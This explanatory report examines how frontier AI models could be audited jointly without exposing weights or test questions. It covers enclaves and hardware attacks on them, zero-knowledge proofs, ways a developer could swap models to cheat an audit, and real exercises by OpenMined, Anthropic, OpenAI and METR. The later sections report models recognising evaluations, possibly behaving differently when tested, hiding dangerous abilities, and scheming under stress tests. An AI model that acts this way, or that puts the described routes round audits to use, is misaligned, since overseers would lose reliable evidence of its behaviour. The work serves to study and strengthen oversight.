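Differential privacy hides the result on a single prompt but not the model's failure rate, which is what the audit is meant to reveal. Hiding a developer's entire contribution to a joint total would take far more noise. Each developer's count can range from 0 to 1,000, so with ε = 1 the noise would have a standard deviation of about 1,414, while the total for three models can't exceed 3,000. The method suits data whose rows are people, as in design C, because each person's influence on a statistic is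 small.

Accuracy also depends on when the noise is added. In Jin and colleagues' tests on photographs in ten classes, an unprotected model reached 90% accuracy after 20 passes through the data. After 100 passes, a model with noise added inside the secure computation scored between 64% and 74%, depending on ε. When each feature party instead added noise to its own embeddings before sending them, accuracy was only 10% to 28%, where guessing would give 10%. Accuracy is lower in that case because a party acting alone has to disguise every row, while the servers can sum the contributions of many rows before adding noise.

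When each token gets its own noise, the privacy loss also adds up across the prompt. *SpliTEE* (2026) combines an enclave with differential privacy to run small language models, and in one setting each of a prompt's n tokens gets an ε of 1/√n. Adding these gives the whole prompt an ε of √n, or 10 for a 100-token prompt, which is a weak guarantee.

Adding noise to gradients can hide labels, as in Marvell. But neither noise nor other protections easily prevent attacks that use a trained bottom model and a few known labels, as Kang, Luo and colleagues (2022) found in *A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning*.

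### Bringing the model and the test together in an enclave

A secure enclave can run the model at close to normal speed because the chip works on ordinary, unencrypted numbers inside an isolated area. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, explains how outsiders can check what a machine has loaded without seeing the contents. In an audit, the process would work roughly as follows:

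1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that will run the model on the test and release only certain results. They each calculate the program's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The machine loads the program into an enclave. The processor signs a report, called an attestation, which contains the hash and a random number that the parties have just supplied.
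3. Both parties check the signature, the hash and the random number, which shows that the report isn't an old one.
4. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Only the program inside the enclave has the keys.
5. The program runs the test, releases the agreed results and deletes everything else.

The machine's owner can't read the questions, and the auditor can't read the weights, or the answers unless the parties agreed to release them. This arrangement therefore works best when a program can score the answers. Bicakci stresses that an attestation shows which program processed the data, not whether its verdict was fair or correct.

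Recent Nvidia chips extend the enclave from the main processor to the AI chip. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same machine with the protection on and off. With the protection on, a well-configured system answered queries 1–3% more slowly, including when it ran a model with 229 billion weights. With standard software, the slowdown could reach 30–40%. Training slowed by 10–13%. Both researchers work for a company called Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection was secure.

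The slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic between chips, while the calculations run at full speed. Each instruction the main processor sent to the AI chip took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a simulated model with 181 instructions per step, each step took 2.41 times as long, but sending them all as one bundle reduced this to 1.04 times. *EnclaveX* (2026) also reports that the slowdown on the H200 chip shrinks as the chip processes more text at once.

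*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a larger slowdown on the older H100. Tokens per second fell by 15% for a model with 7 billion weights and by 17% for one with 30 billion. An auditor could easily tolerate either slowdown. But Asad and Grunseid tested a single machine with eight chips, and they expect protection to be harder when a model's traffic passes between machines.

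### Attacks on the hardware

An enclave's security depends on the chip it runs on. In October 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each uses a device costing about $1,000 or less that sits between a server's processor and its memory. The attacks exploit the fact that the processors always encrypt the same data in the same place to the same value. TEE.fail extracted the keys that processors use to sign attestations, which would let an attacker forge a report that a program was running in an enclave when it wasn't.

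Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim their products resist physical attacks of this kind. That may be reasonable when a bank rents computers from a cloud company, because the cloud company has little reason to tamper with its own servers. But an AI developer that hosts its own audit has both access to the machine and a motive to tamper with it.

The parties could put the machine in a building that neither of them controls, with guards and cameras. They would again rely on a third party, but it would only have to keep people away from the machine and would never need to see the model or the test. Someone who broke in could take both, so a single enclave holding several developers' models would be an especially valuable target. Testing each model in its own enclave and combining only the results would be safer.

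### Which method suits which design?

| Method | Current cost | A: probe on one model | B: same prompts, several models | C: shared accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure totals | Almost none | Little use, as only one developer takes part | Total failures, or how many models fail each prompt | Totals across companies, such as the number of suspicious accounts |
| Secure computation on models' outputs | Probably seconds for counts, hours for training | Hides activations from the auditor and labels from the developer | Counts shared failures without listing the prompts | Hides embeddings and labels while training the classifier |
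| Running the whole model on encrypted or shared data | Thousands of times slower, or worse | Impractical for frontier models | Hides questions, but only small models are feasible | Not needed, as developers already have the conversations |
| Differential privacy | Little computing, but less accurate results | Hides one transcript's effect on the probe | Hides the result on one prompt | Protects people in overall statistics, but not in their own risk scores |
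| Secure enclave | About 1–20% slower on current chips | Hides prompts, labels and weights | Hides prompts and weights | Hides user records while the companies combine them |

For designs A and B, the best current combination is to run each model in an enclave and combine the results with secure computation. Bicakci suggests a similar division for grant evaluation, because cryptography is practical for adding up scores but not for running the model. Design C needs no enclave for the language models, but its secure computation would have to process records from a very large number of accounts. That computation would still reveal a score for each suspicious person, and adding enough noise to hide the person's records would make the score useless.

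### What the result gives away

All these methods except differential privacy are designed to deliver the agreed result exactly, so they can't hide anything that the recipient can work out from it. An auditor that decrypts a full set of logits from a homomorphically encrypted run can use them to recover the model's last layer, just as it could with ordinary logits. If two developers contribute to a securely computed total, each can subtract its own count and learn the other's.

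A trained model is also a result, and it can reveal the data it was trained on. Jin and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell which photographs a model had been trained on. The attack had an AUC of 0.68 against an unprotected model. Adding noise reduced the AUC to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Encrypting the training wouldn't have lowered it, because the attacker needs only the finished model.

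Two results can reveal more together than either does alone. Suppose three developers publish a securely computed total of 150 failures, and a week later two of them repeat the calculation with the same models and prompts and publish a total of 120. Anyone can then work out that the third model failed 30 times, even if both calculations were perfectly secure. The parties therefore need to agree in advance on every result they will release, including results from later rounds.

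## How can an auditor check that the right model was run?

The methods that keep a model secret also make it easier to swap in a different one. Suppose a developer's flagship model fails on 50 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and a more cautious version fails on 5. The developer can run the cautious version and submit 5. Secure computation will correctly add that number to the other developers' counts, and no outsider will see the weights or the calculation that produced it.

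### From the weights to the customer

To rule this out, the auditor needs a chain of evidence that starts with the weights and ends with the replies customers receive.

The check starts when the developer publishes a hash of the weights file, which identifies the weights without revealing them. The hash doesn't show what the model does, or whether the developer has a more dangerous one. It also doesn't cover other things that affect the model's behaviour, such as hidden instructions and the rule for choosing each word. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) therefore has the developer commit to these as well.

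Next, a secure enclave loads the file, calculates its hash and includes the hash in its attestation. The auditor can compare this with the published hash without seeing the weights, but has to trust the chip's maker and whoever guards the machine against physical attacks. Song adds that this approach works only on particular chips, which don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

The enclave then runs the test and signs a record containing the score and the hashes of the model and the test. The signing key has to stay inside the enclave, because otherwise the developer could sign a false record. Even a genuine record can mislead if the developer runs the test ten times and shows the auditor only the best result. The auditor can prevent this by issuing a random number for each run and demanding a result for every number issued.

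Finally, customers must receive the version that passed the audit. An outside evaluator normally can't confirm this, as Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A company can save money by sending some requests to a smaller model, storing the weights less precisely, skipping layers, shortening the model's reasoning or reusing old answers. Song points out that customers can't detect occasional shortcuts like these from the text alone.

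To attest every reply, the company would have to run its whole service in enclaves. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a less demanding check. The service stores a compact hash of the model's activations with each reply, and a checker later repeats the calculation and compares the result with the hash. In the paper's tests, this detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. But the checker needs the weights, so for a closed model the checker would have to be an enclave or someone the developer trusts.

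The evidence also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A published hash makes a change easy to notice but doesn't show how large it is, because a trivial correction alters the hash as much as a new model does. The auditor and developer would therefore need to agree in advance which changes require a new test.

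### Rechecking a random sample

VFL researchers have built a way to check a party's calculations without seeing its data. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning*, call it VeFIA. It guards against a feature party that trains honestly but later alters its data or bottom model to spoil the joint predictions. It works as follows:

1. Before the parties match their rows, an enclave on the feature party's machine stores a hash of that party's data. After training, the label party checks that the bottom model is accurate enough, and the enclave stores a hash of its weights.
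2. When the label party wants predictions, the feature party calculates the embeddings on its ordinary, faster chips.
3. The label party secretly sends the enclave a random selection of the row numbers. The enclave checks the data and weights against the stored hashes and recalculates those embeddings. To save time, it runs only the early layers and sends the results to a coordinator, which runs the rest.
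4. The label party compares the two sets of embeddings. A mismatch means that the feature party altered something.

In tests on four datasets, VeFIA detected every altered output it rechecked and raised no false alarms. Three older defences, which look for unusual embeddings, detected 29% on average. VeFIA added 0.56% overhead, because the enclave works in parallel and rechecks only as many rows as it can finish in the same time.

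The chance of catching a cheat depends on how many outputs the feature party alters. If it alters a fraction K of a large number of outputs, the chance that n random checks catch at least one is

1 − (1 − K)ⁿ

With K = 5.4%, a chance of 99.99% requires

n = ln(0.0001)/ln(0.946) ≈ 166

Huang and colleagues report that VeFIA detects tampering with 99.99% probability when more than 5.4% of outputs are affected, but that threshold is an average of four very different results. On card payments, the enclave rechecked about 40% of the outputs, and the threshold was 0.01%. On small photographs, it could recheck only about 50 of 15,000, and the threshold was 11.2%. Even 11.2% looks optimistic, because the sampling formula gives about 16% and random checks can't achieve a lower threshold than that. The researchers probably ran too few trials to measure a 0.01% chance of missing tampering.

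Auditors looking for rare failures would need many more checks, because if only five answers out of 1,000 look bad, a developer that wants to hide a dangerous model has no reason to alter 54.

| Altered answers out of 1,000 | Chance that 166 checks catch at least one | Checks needed for a 99.99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | Over 99.99% | 153 |
| 5 | 60% | 840 |
| 1 | 17% | 1,000 |

For the test itself, the auditor should therefore have every answer calculated in the enclave. VeFIA relies on sampling because older enclaves are slow, which is much less of a problem on recent AI chips. An audit also couldn't divide the work as VeFIA does, because the coordinator receives most of the bottom model, and a frontier developer would have to hand over most of its weights.

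Sampling suits the check on customers' replies better, because there are far too many replies to recheck them all. If a company sends 1% of requests to a cheaper model, 917 random checks have a 99.99% chance of catching at least one, whether the company answers a million requests or a billion. But a mismatch in the text doesn't prove cheating. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that a language model's results can change slightly with the software and with how many requests the chip processes together. One such difference can change a word and every word after it.

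### Proving the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation was done correctly without using an enclave or revealing the weights. This is possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it.

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the developer reports the last number as 13. The auditor picks two random numbers, 5 and 7, and writes them as a column. Multiplying B by this column gives (10, 26), and multiplying A by that result gives (62, 134). Multiplying the developer's reported product by the original column gives (62, 141), so the reported product must be wrong. For matrices with n rows and n columns, this check takes about n² steps, while the usual way of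 multiplying them takes about n³.

The check works only if the developer can't predict the random numbers. In a real proof, the auditor also can't see A or B, so the process has more steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a code that fixes their values without revealing them.
2. It runs the model and commits to the intermediate results.
3. A hash of these commitments supplies the random numbers, so the developer can't choose false results to fit them.
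4. The developer answers the resulting checks, with masks that hide the weights, and the auditor verifies the answers against the commitments.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied such proofs to test scores, so that a company could prove that a model with fixed, private weights had reached a stated accuracy or fairness score on public test data. Proofs for language models were slow at the time. zkLLM, a system from the same year, took 388 seconds to prove one calculation by Llama 2 7B and 2.4 seconds to check the proof, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

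Researchers later divided the work by layer. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs with a chain of hashes. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only randomly chosen layers, much as VeFIA rechecks only some rows, and includes one run on a model with 70 billion weights.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which has proved results from Llama 4 Maverick, one of the largest models so far. Maverick has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Solberg published Sable the same month.

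| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Proving time | 388 seconds | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Checking time | 2.4 seconds | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Size of proof | 183 kB | 19 MB | 135 MiB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

FlashProve is fast enough for a multiple-choice audit. Pogorelec reports that it proves 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip. At that rate, a developer could prove the answers to 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each in about 2.6 hours, after 39 minutes of preparation for the model. The auditor would need just under five hours to check the proofs. Proving still takes 72 to 94 times as much computation as running the model normally.

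Longer answers are harder to check. By default, FlashProve checks only the one token that follows the text, which is enough when the answer is A, B, C or D. Solberg explains that an optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard, and that it accepts a reply that was cut short as a complete, shorter one. Sable proves the whole reply, including where it stops. However, it isn't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

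Both systems also run their proofs on a slightly different version of the model. Chips normally run language models with rounded decimal numbers, but the proofs need exact whole numbers, so the researchers convert the model first. The conversion changes the most likely next token at 7–9% of positions with FlashProve and 14% with Sable. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models still scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. But an auditor looking for one dangerous answer in 10,000 can't assume that both versions give it to the same prompts. The developer could avoid the problem by selling the converted version, which with Sable runs at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit format when handling 32 requests at once.

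Song proposes proving random parts of the original calculation, with an allowance for rounding. By default, the system is designed to catch a company that does at least half of the calculation wrongly or replaces at least half of the tokens. That may reassure a customer who suspects the company of using a cheaper model, but it would be little use against a developer who could hide a dangerous answer by changing a few words. Lowering the threshold to 10% would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The full method has so far run only on small models, and took 450 seconds for one with 0.6 billion weights.

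The software may also contain mistakes. FlashProve's team used Lean, a proof-checking language, to verify the protocol's mathematics. But according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working program match.

### Proofs, enclaves and new chips

An attested audit avoids most of these drawbacks by running the original model in an enclave. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard tests on Llama 3.1 and was also meant to let users verify that they were talking to the model that had passed.

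Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose stronger hardware for agreements between countries in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secrets, including the key it uses to sign statements. Anyone could inspect the design. The device could certify a model's test score without revealing the model, or show that training had used less than an agreed amount of computing. Nobody had built one when they wrote the paper, and they expected early versions to compromise on security.

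| | Zero-knowledge proof | Attested audit | Hardware-enabled guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor relies on | Mathematics and the checking software | The chip's maker and guards around the machine | The case, the open design and a secure supply chain |
| Extra computing | About 70–95 times with FlashProve | About 1–20% on current chips | Unknown |
| Can it hide the questions from the developer? | No, because the developer runs the model | Yes | Yes |
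| Stage | Prototype on a 400-billion-weight model | Prototypes and pilots on small models | Proposal |

For a secret safety test, an attested audit is better because it hides the questions and runs the model as it is. Proofs are more useful for spot checks on replies to customers, because the company has already seen the customer's question and the customer can verify the proof without trusting the company's hardware. To link the audit to the proofs, the enclave would have to confirm that the model it tested matches the commitment used in the proofs. With FlashProve or Sable, the enclave would therefore have to test the converted version of the model.

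### What a correct calculation can't show

The test may be poor even if every hash matches and every proof is valid. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". A model could refuse 1,000 crude requests for a weapon and still answer a carefully worded one.

The developer may also have trained the model for the test. Publishing the hash before anyone outside the auditor's team sees the questions helps, because any later change to the weights would change the hash. But the developer could still have trained the model on similar questions, or on old ones that the auditor reused. It could also have taught the model to hide a dangerous ability. Petrie and colleagues call making tests robust to such training "a very difficult open problem". They think hardware could plausibly verify that no such training took place, but that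 it would be hard to do this without revealing private details.

Proofs about training exist, but on a much smaller scale than frontier training, which uses trillions of tokens. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 131 seconds of proving for 512 tokens on a model with 13 billion weights, excluding the time to commit to the weights.

A model may also recognise a test by itself. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own figure for the model is 43%, but this covers only cases in automated audits where the model's internals showed signs of test awareness linked to a specific choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026),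 cheema objects that Anthropic published little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Hashes and proofs can't detect a model that behaves differently when it is being tested, because the same weights run in both settings. The cars in the Volkswagen scandal likewise ran the same software on the road as in the laboratory. Signed replies could help indirectly. If every customer's reply came with evidence of which model produced it, an auditor could send test questions through ordinary customer accounts, mixed with everyday requests, and still know which model had answered. The test would be harder for the developer to spot, and might be harder for the model too, unless the questions themselves gave it away.

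## What have developers and auditors tried so far?

Developers and auditors have tried most parts of a joint audit, but nobody appears to have combined them. Outsiders have tested a single owner's model or data without seeing it. Rival developers have taken part in shared tests, but somebody always had to see each company's results.

### Questions about data the auditor can't see

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has a procedure for studying private data. An outsider writes code to answer a question, the data's owner reads the code and decides whether to run it, and the outsider receives only the answer. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how researchers used this procedure for the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content that formed after the 2019 terrorist shootings in Christchurch,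 New Zealand.

In 2023 the French video site Dailymotion uploaded a table to a secure server, listing videos' titles, tags and how strongly the site's algorithm recommended them. Outside researchers wanted to know whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. They wrote their code using mock data with the same columns, and Dailymotion checked it before running it on the real table. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately boost highly suggestive videos. Because they never saw the data, the company didn't need a long legal review.

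The finding is only as reliable as the table, and the researchers could not have noticed if Dailymotion had left out awkward videos. Beers and Toner list checks for deleted records and swapped models among the features OpenMined could add later.

In *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, OpenMined describes using the same procedure on a language model's training data. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, held more than 200,000 documents. The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) had supplied some of them from a non-public set about three common biological agents. The evaluator searched by keyword for these agents, which stood in for more dangerous ones, without reading any documents.

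| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |

For RSV, the search flagged about five and a half times as many documents as were relevant (0.60/0.11), yet missed 40% of the relevant ones. The partners could measure these errors because they already knew which documents were relevant. In a real audit, an evaluator who received only the count could be badly wrong without knowing it. OpenMined therefore advises evaluators to measure how well a method works before running it on hidden data. It deferred the problem of proving that the code had run on the promised documents.

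### A secret model and a secret test

The evaluator had no secrets in those two trials, but in OpenMined's trial with Anthropic and the UK institute, both sides had information to protect. Anthropic supplied a model, the institute supplied biology questions, and both went into a secure enclave. Anthropic could read the code that fed the questions to the model, but not the questions. The enclave issued certificates showing that it had run only the code both sides had approved. Once everything was loaded, the test took under two hours.

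However, both the model and the questions used in the trial were already public. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the questions came from the CAMEL Biology dataset. The trial therefore showed that a company and a government body could agree on a procedure and carry it out, but not that the enclave could protect valuable secrets. GPT-2 is also tiny, with at most 1.5 billion weights. Beers and Toner expect the largest models to need significant engineering work but say that the basic research problems are solved. Later speed tests on much larger models support this view, but the 2025 attacks on enclave hardware suggest that they were too optimistic about security.

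Beers and Toner also conclude that companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse access. Even if that is right, a company can still refuse without giving a reason. The owner could reject any question in all of these trials, so Beers and Toner want laws that would make companies accept some research they would rather decline.

Each trial also had only one owner. OpenMined is helping the national statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy analyse their data jointly. That project is closer in form to a joint audit, but it doesn't test AI models.

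### Rivals testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) says it used Anthropic's public interface, and that both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Each company kept its weights private, but it had to send its test prompts to its rival's models, so the rival could have recorded them.

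| What OpenAI tested | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Tried to extract a password from the model's instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, in about 20 versions each | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models |
| Factual accuracy | Questions about people and other facts, without web access | The Claude models declined up to 70% of questions; o3 gave more correct answers but also more false ones |
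| Scheming | 13 scenarios that tempted the model to deceive, with 100 runs of each | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; almost no difference between the companies |

The jailbreak scores were misleading. An AI grader had marked the answers, and when OpenAI's staff read a large sample of the apparent failures, they concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. The grader often missed polite or partial refusals, which were more common from the Claude models. OpenAI did not need to cheat for its test to put a competitor at a disadvantage. If a secure protocol had released only the number of failures, that number would have included the grading errors, and nobody could have read the answers to find them.

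One part of the exercise was a small version of design B, in which several models answer the same prompts. OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor who never gives away the answer, then tried to talk it into giving it away. All the models resisted seven of the prompts, mostly far-fetched ones such as a claim that the tutor had won an award. The most effective prompt, from a supposed fellow tutor evaluating the model's teaching, fooled all but one model. Of the two best models, Sonnet 4 was more likely to accept a claim that the rules had changed, and o3 was more likely to give in to an appeal to authority or kindness. OpenAI could compare the models prompt by prompt because it had its own results and could query Claude like any other customer.

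OpenAI warns against treating the results as a fair ranking. It developed most of the scheming scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models, and its staff knew those models far better than Anthropic's. With 13 scenarios and 100 runs of each, chance would usually shift a model's average by less than 1.5 percentage points. A different choice of scenarios could shift it much more, because scores varied widely between scenarios. The scenarios were also all deliberately stressful, so the rates don't measure how often the models scheme in ordinary use.

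Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in turn and found no serious misalignment in any of them, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). It rated o3 the most robust, but found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Anthropic's researchers called the science of alignment evaluation "new and far from mature", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. According to VentureBeat, they also justified the exchange on the practical grounds that a test scenario involves so many choices that no single team can explore all the useful ones.

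Soon afterwards, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access in a dispute over its terms of use. Both companies said this was unrelated to the exchange, according to Briefly's summary of Techzine's article. Still, the withdrawal shows how fragile such an arrangement is when each side is also the other's customer and competitor. Neither company appears to have published a second exchange of this kind.

### Shared auditors

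Governments have tried the reverse arrangement, with two auditors and one developer. In late 2024 the British and American AI institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before release. They could compare findings on one model, but couldn't determine whether two companies' models had the same weakness.

Access has remained a problem since then. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026 but could not verify that the final version of its safeguards worked. OpenAI said it had fixed an earlier problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. An attestation could have shown the institute which version it was testing, but the institute would still have needed the chance to test it.

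The closest thing to a joint audit so far is an exercise in February and March 2026, in which METR, a nonprofit evaluator, assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The four rivals were willing to admit the same auditor over the same period, without any cryptography to keep their information apart. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists another exercise from August to October.

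The same list labels METR's evaluations of OpenAI's recent models as partnerships, but METR's June 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen had no company involvement. Anyone can download those Chinese models, so an auditor can include them in a comparison without permission.

### What METR learned from unpublished evidence

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of its own models. In March, METR (2026) explained that Anthropic had given it an unredacted copy of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work. METR reviewed a February version and a revised one from early March, and published an account of how its two reviews differed.

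A later review shows more clearly what private evidence can add. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR published *Review of the ‘Misalignment in high-stakes settings’ section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

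The private examples changed METR's view of the monitoring, but its overall risk rating still matched Anthropic's. Someone who saw only the two "low" ratings would have assumed that METR had confirmed Anthropic's case. They wouldn't have known whether the risk was low because of good monitoring, which may still work on a stronger model, or because the current model isn't capable enough to do much harm, which may not be true of the next release. The ratings also leave out METR's doubt that its methods would detect a higher risk.

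A joint computation would probably have missed those examples, because the parties have to decide in advance what to calculate. METR's staff could read the evidence before deciding what was important. Once an auditor has found a weakness this way, a protocol could count how often it occurs at several companies. But outsiders can't read the private evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

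### The position in December 2026

OpenAI says it has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-level" access, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms for those two organisations, and Mowshowitz quotes the plans for the other two.

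| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
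| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

This access is much deeper than what OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other in 2025. Transluce's staff will see raw reasoning, internal tests and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce says the access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

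In a September accord with the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX pledged to hire an external auditor by 31 December. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president presented the accord as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies also promised to set up internal safety-monitoring teams by the end of December and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. As Stan notes, though, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If each company hires its own auditor and the auditors all choose different tests, nobody will be able to compare the six reports prompt by prompt.

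A common standards body could solve that problem. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026 to test the most powerful systems before release. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry oversees its own brokers. OpenAI said in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies hope to launch the body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports. They plan to do so without government oversight, although the financial regulator they are copying answers to a government agency.

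None of these arrangements appears to use privacy-preserving computation. The companies are relying on vetted staff, secure rooms and contracts. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices on OpenAI's devices, and the published terms mention neither enclaves nor encrypted computation. Reports about the standards body and the December pledge don't mention them either.

### Who pays, and who may publish

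Auditors need funding, and the companies they audit have most of the money. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the funding for his standards body, because it would need expensive staff and computing power. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Working unpaid protects Transluce's independence, but a nonprofit can't easily do that at six companies. Mowshowitz is worried about Goodfire's role, which he thinks looks like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

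A shared fund would weaken the link between a developer's payment and its audit result, but the large developers could still use the body to write rules that suit them. The Straits Times reports that the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

Control over publication varies more than control over money. METR (2026) disclosed that it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The November agreements are better for the auditors. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how any redactions affect its conclusions.

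The remaining restrictions could still keep important findings from the public. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles for assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication. That delay is reasonable for a jailbreak that attackers could copy, but for a finding about the company's conduct, it mostly gives the company time to prepare a response.

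A secure protocol could stop a company from delaying or editing totals after seeing a bad result, if the parties agree in advance that the computation will release those totals to everyone. A company that expects a bad result can still refuse to take part.

### Competition law

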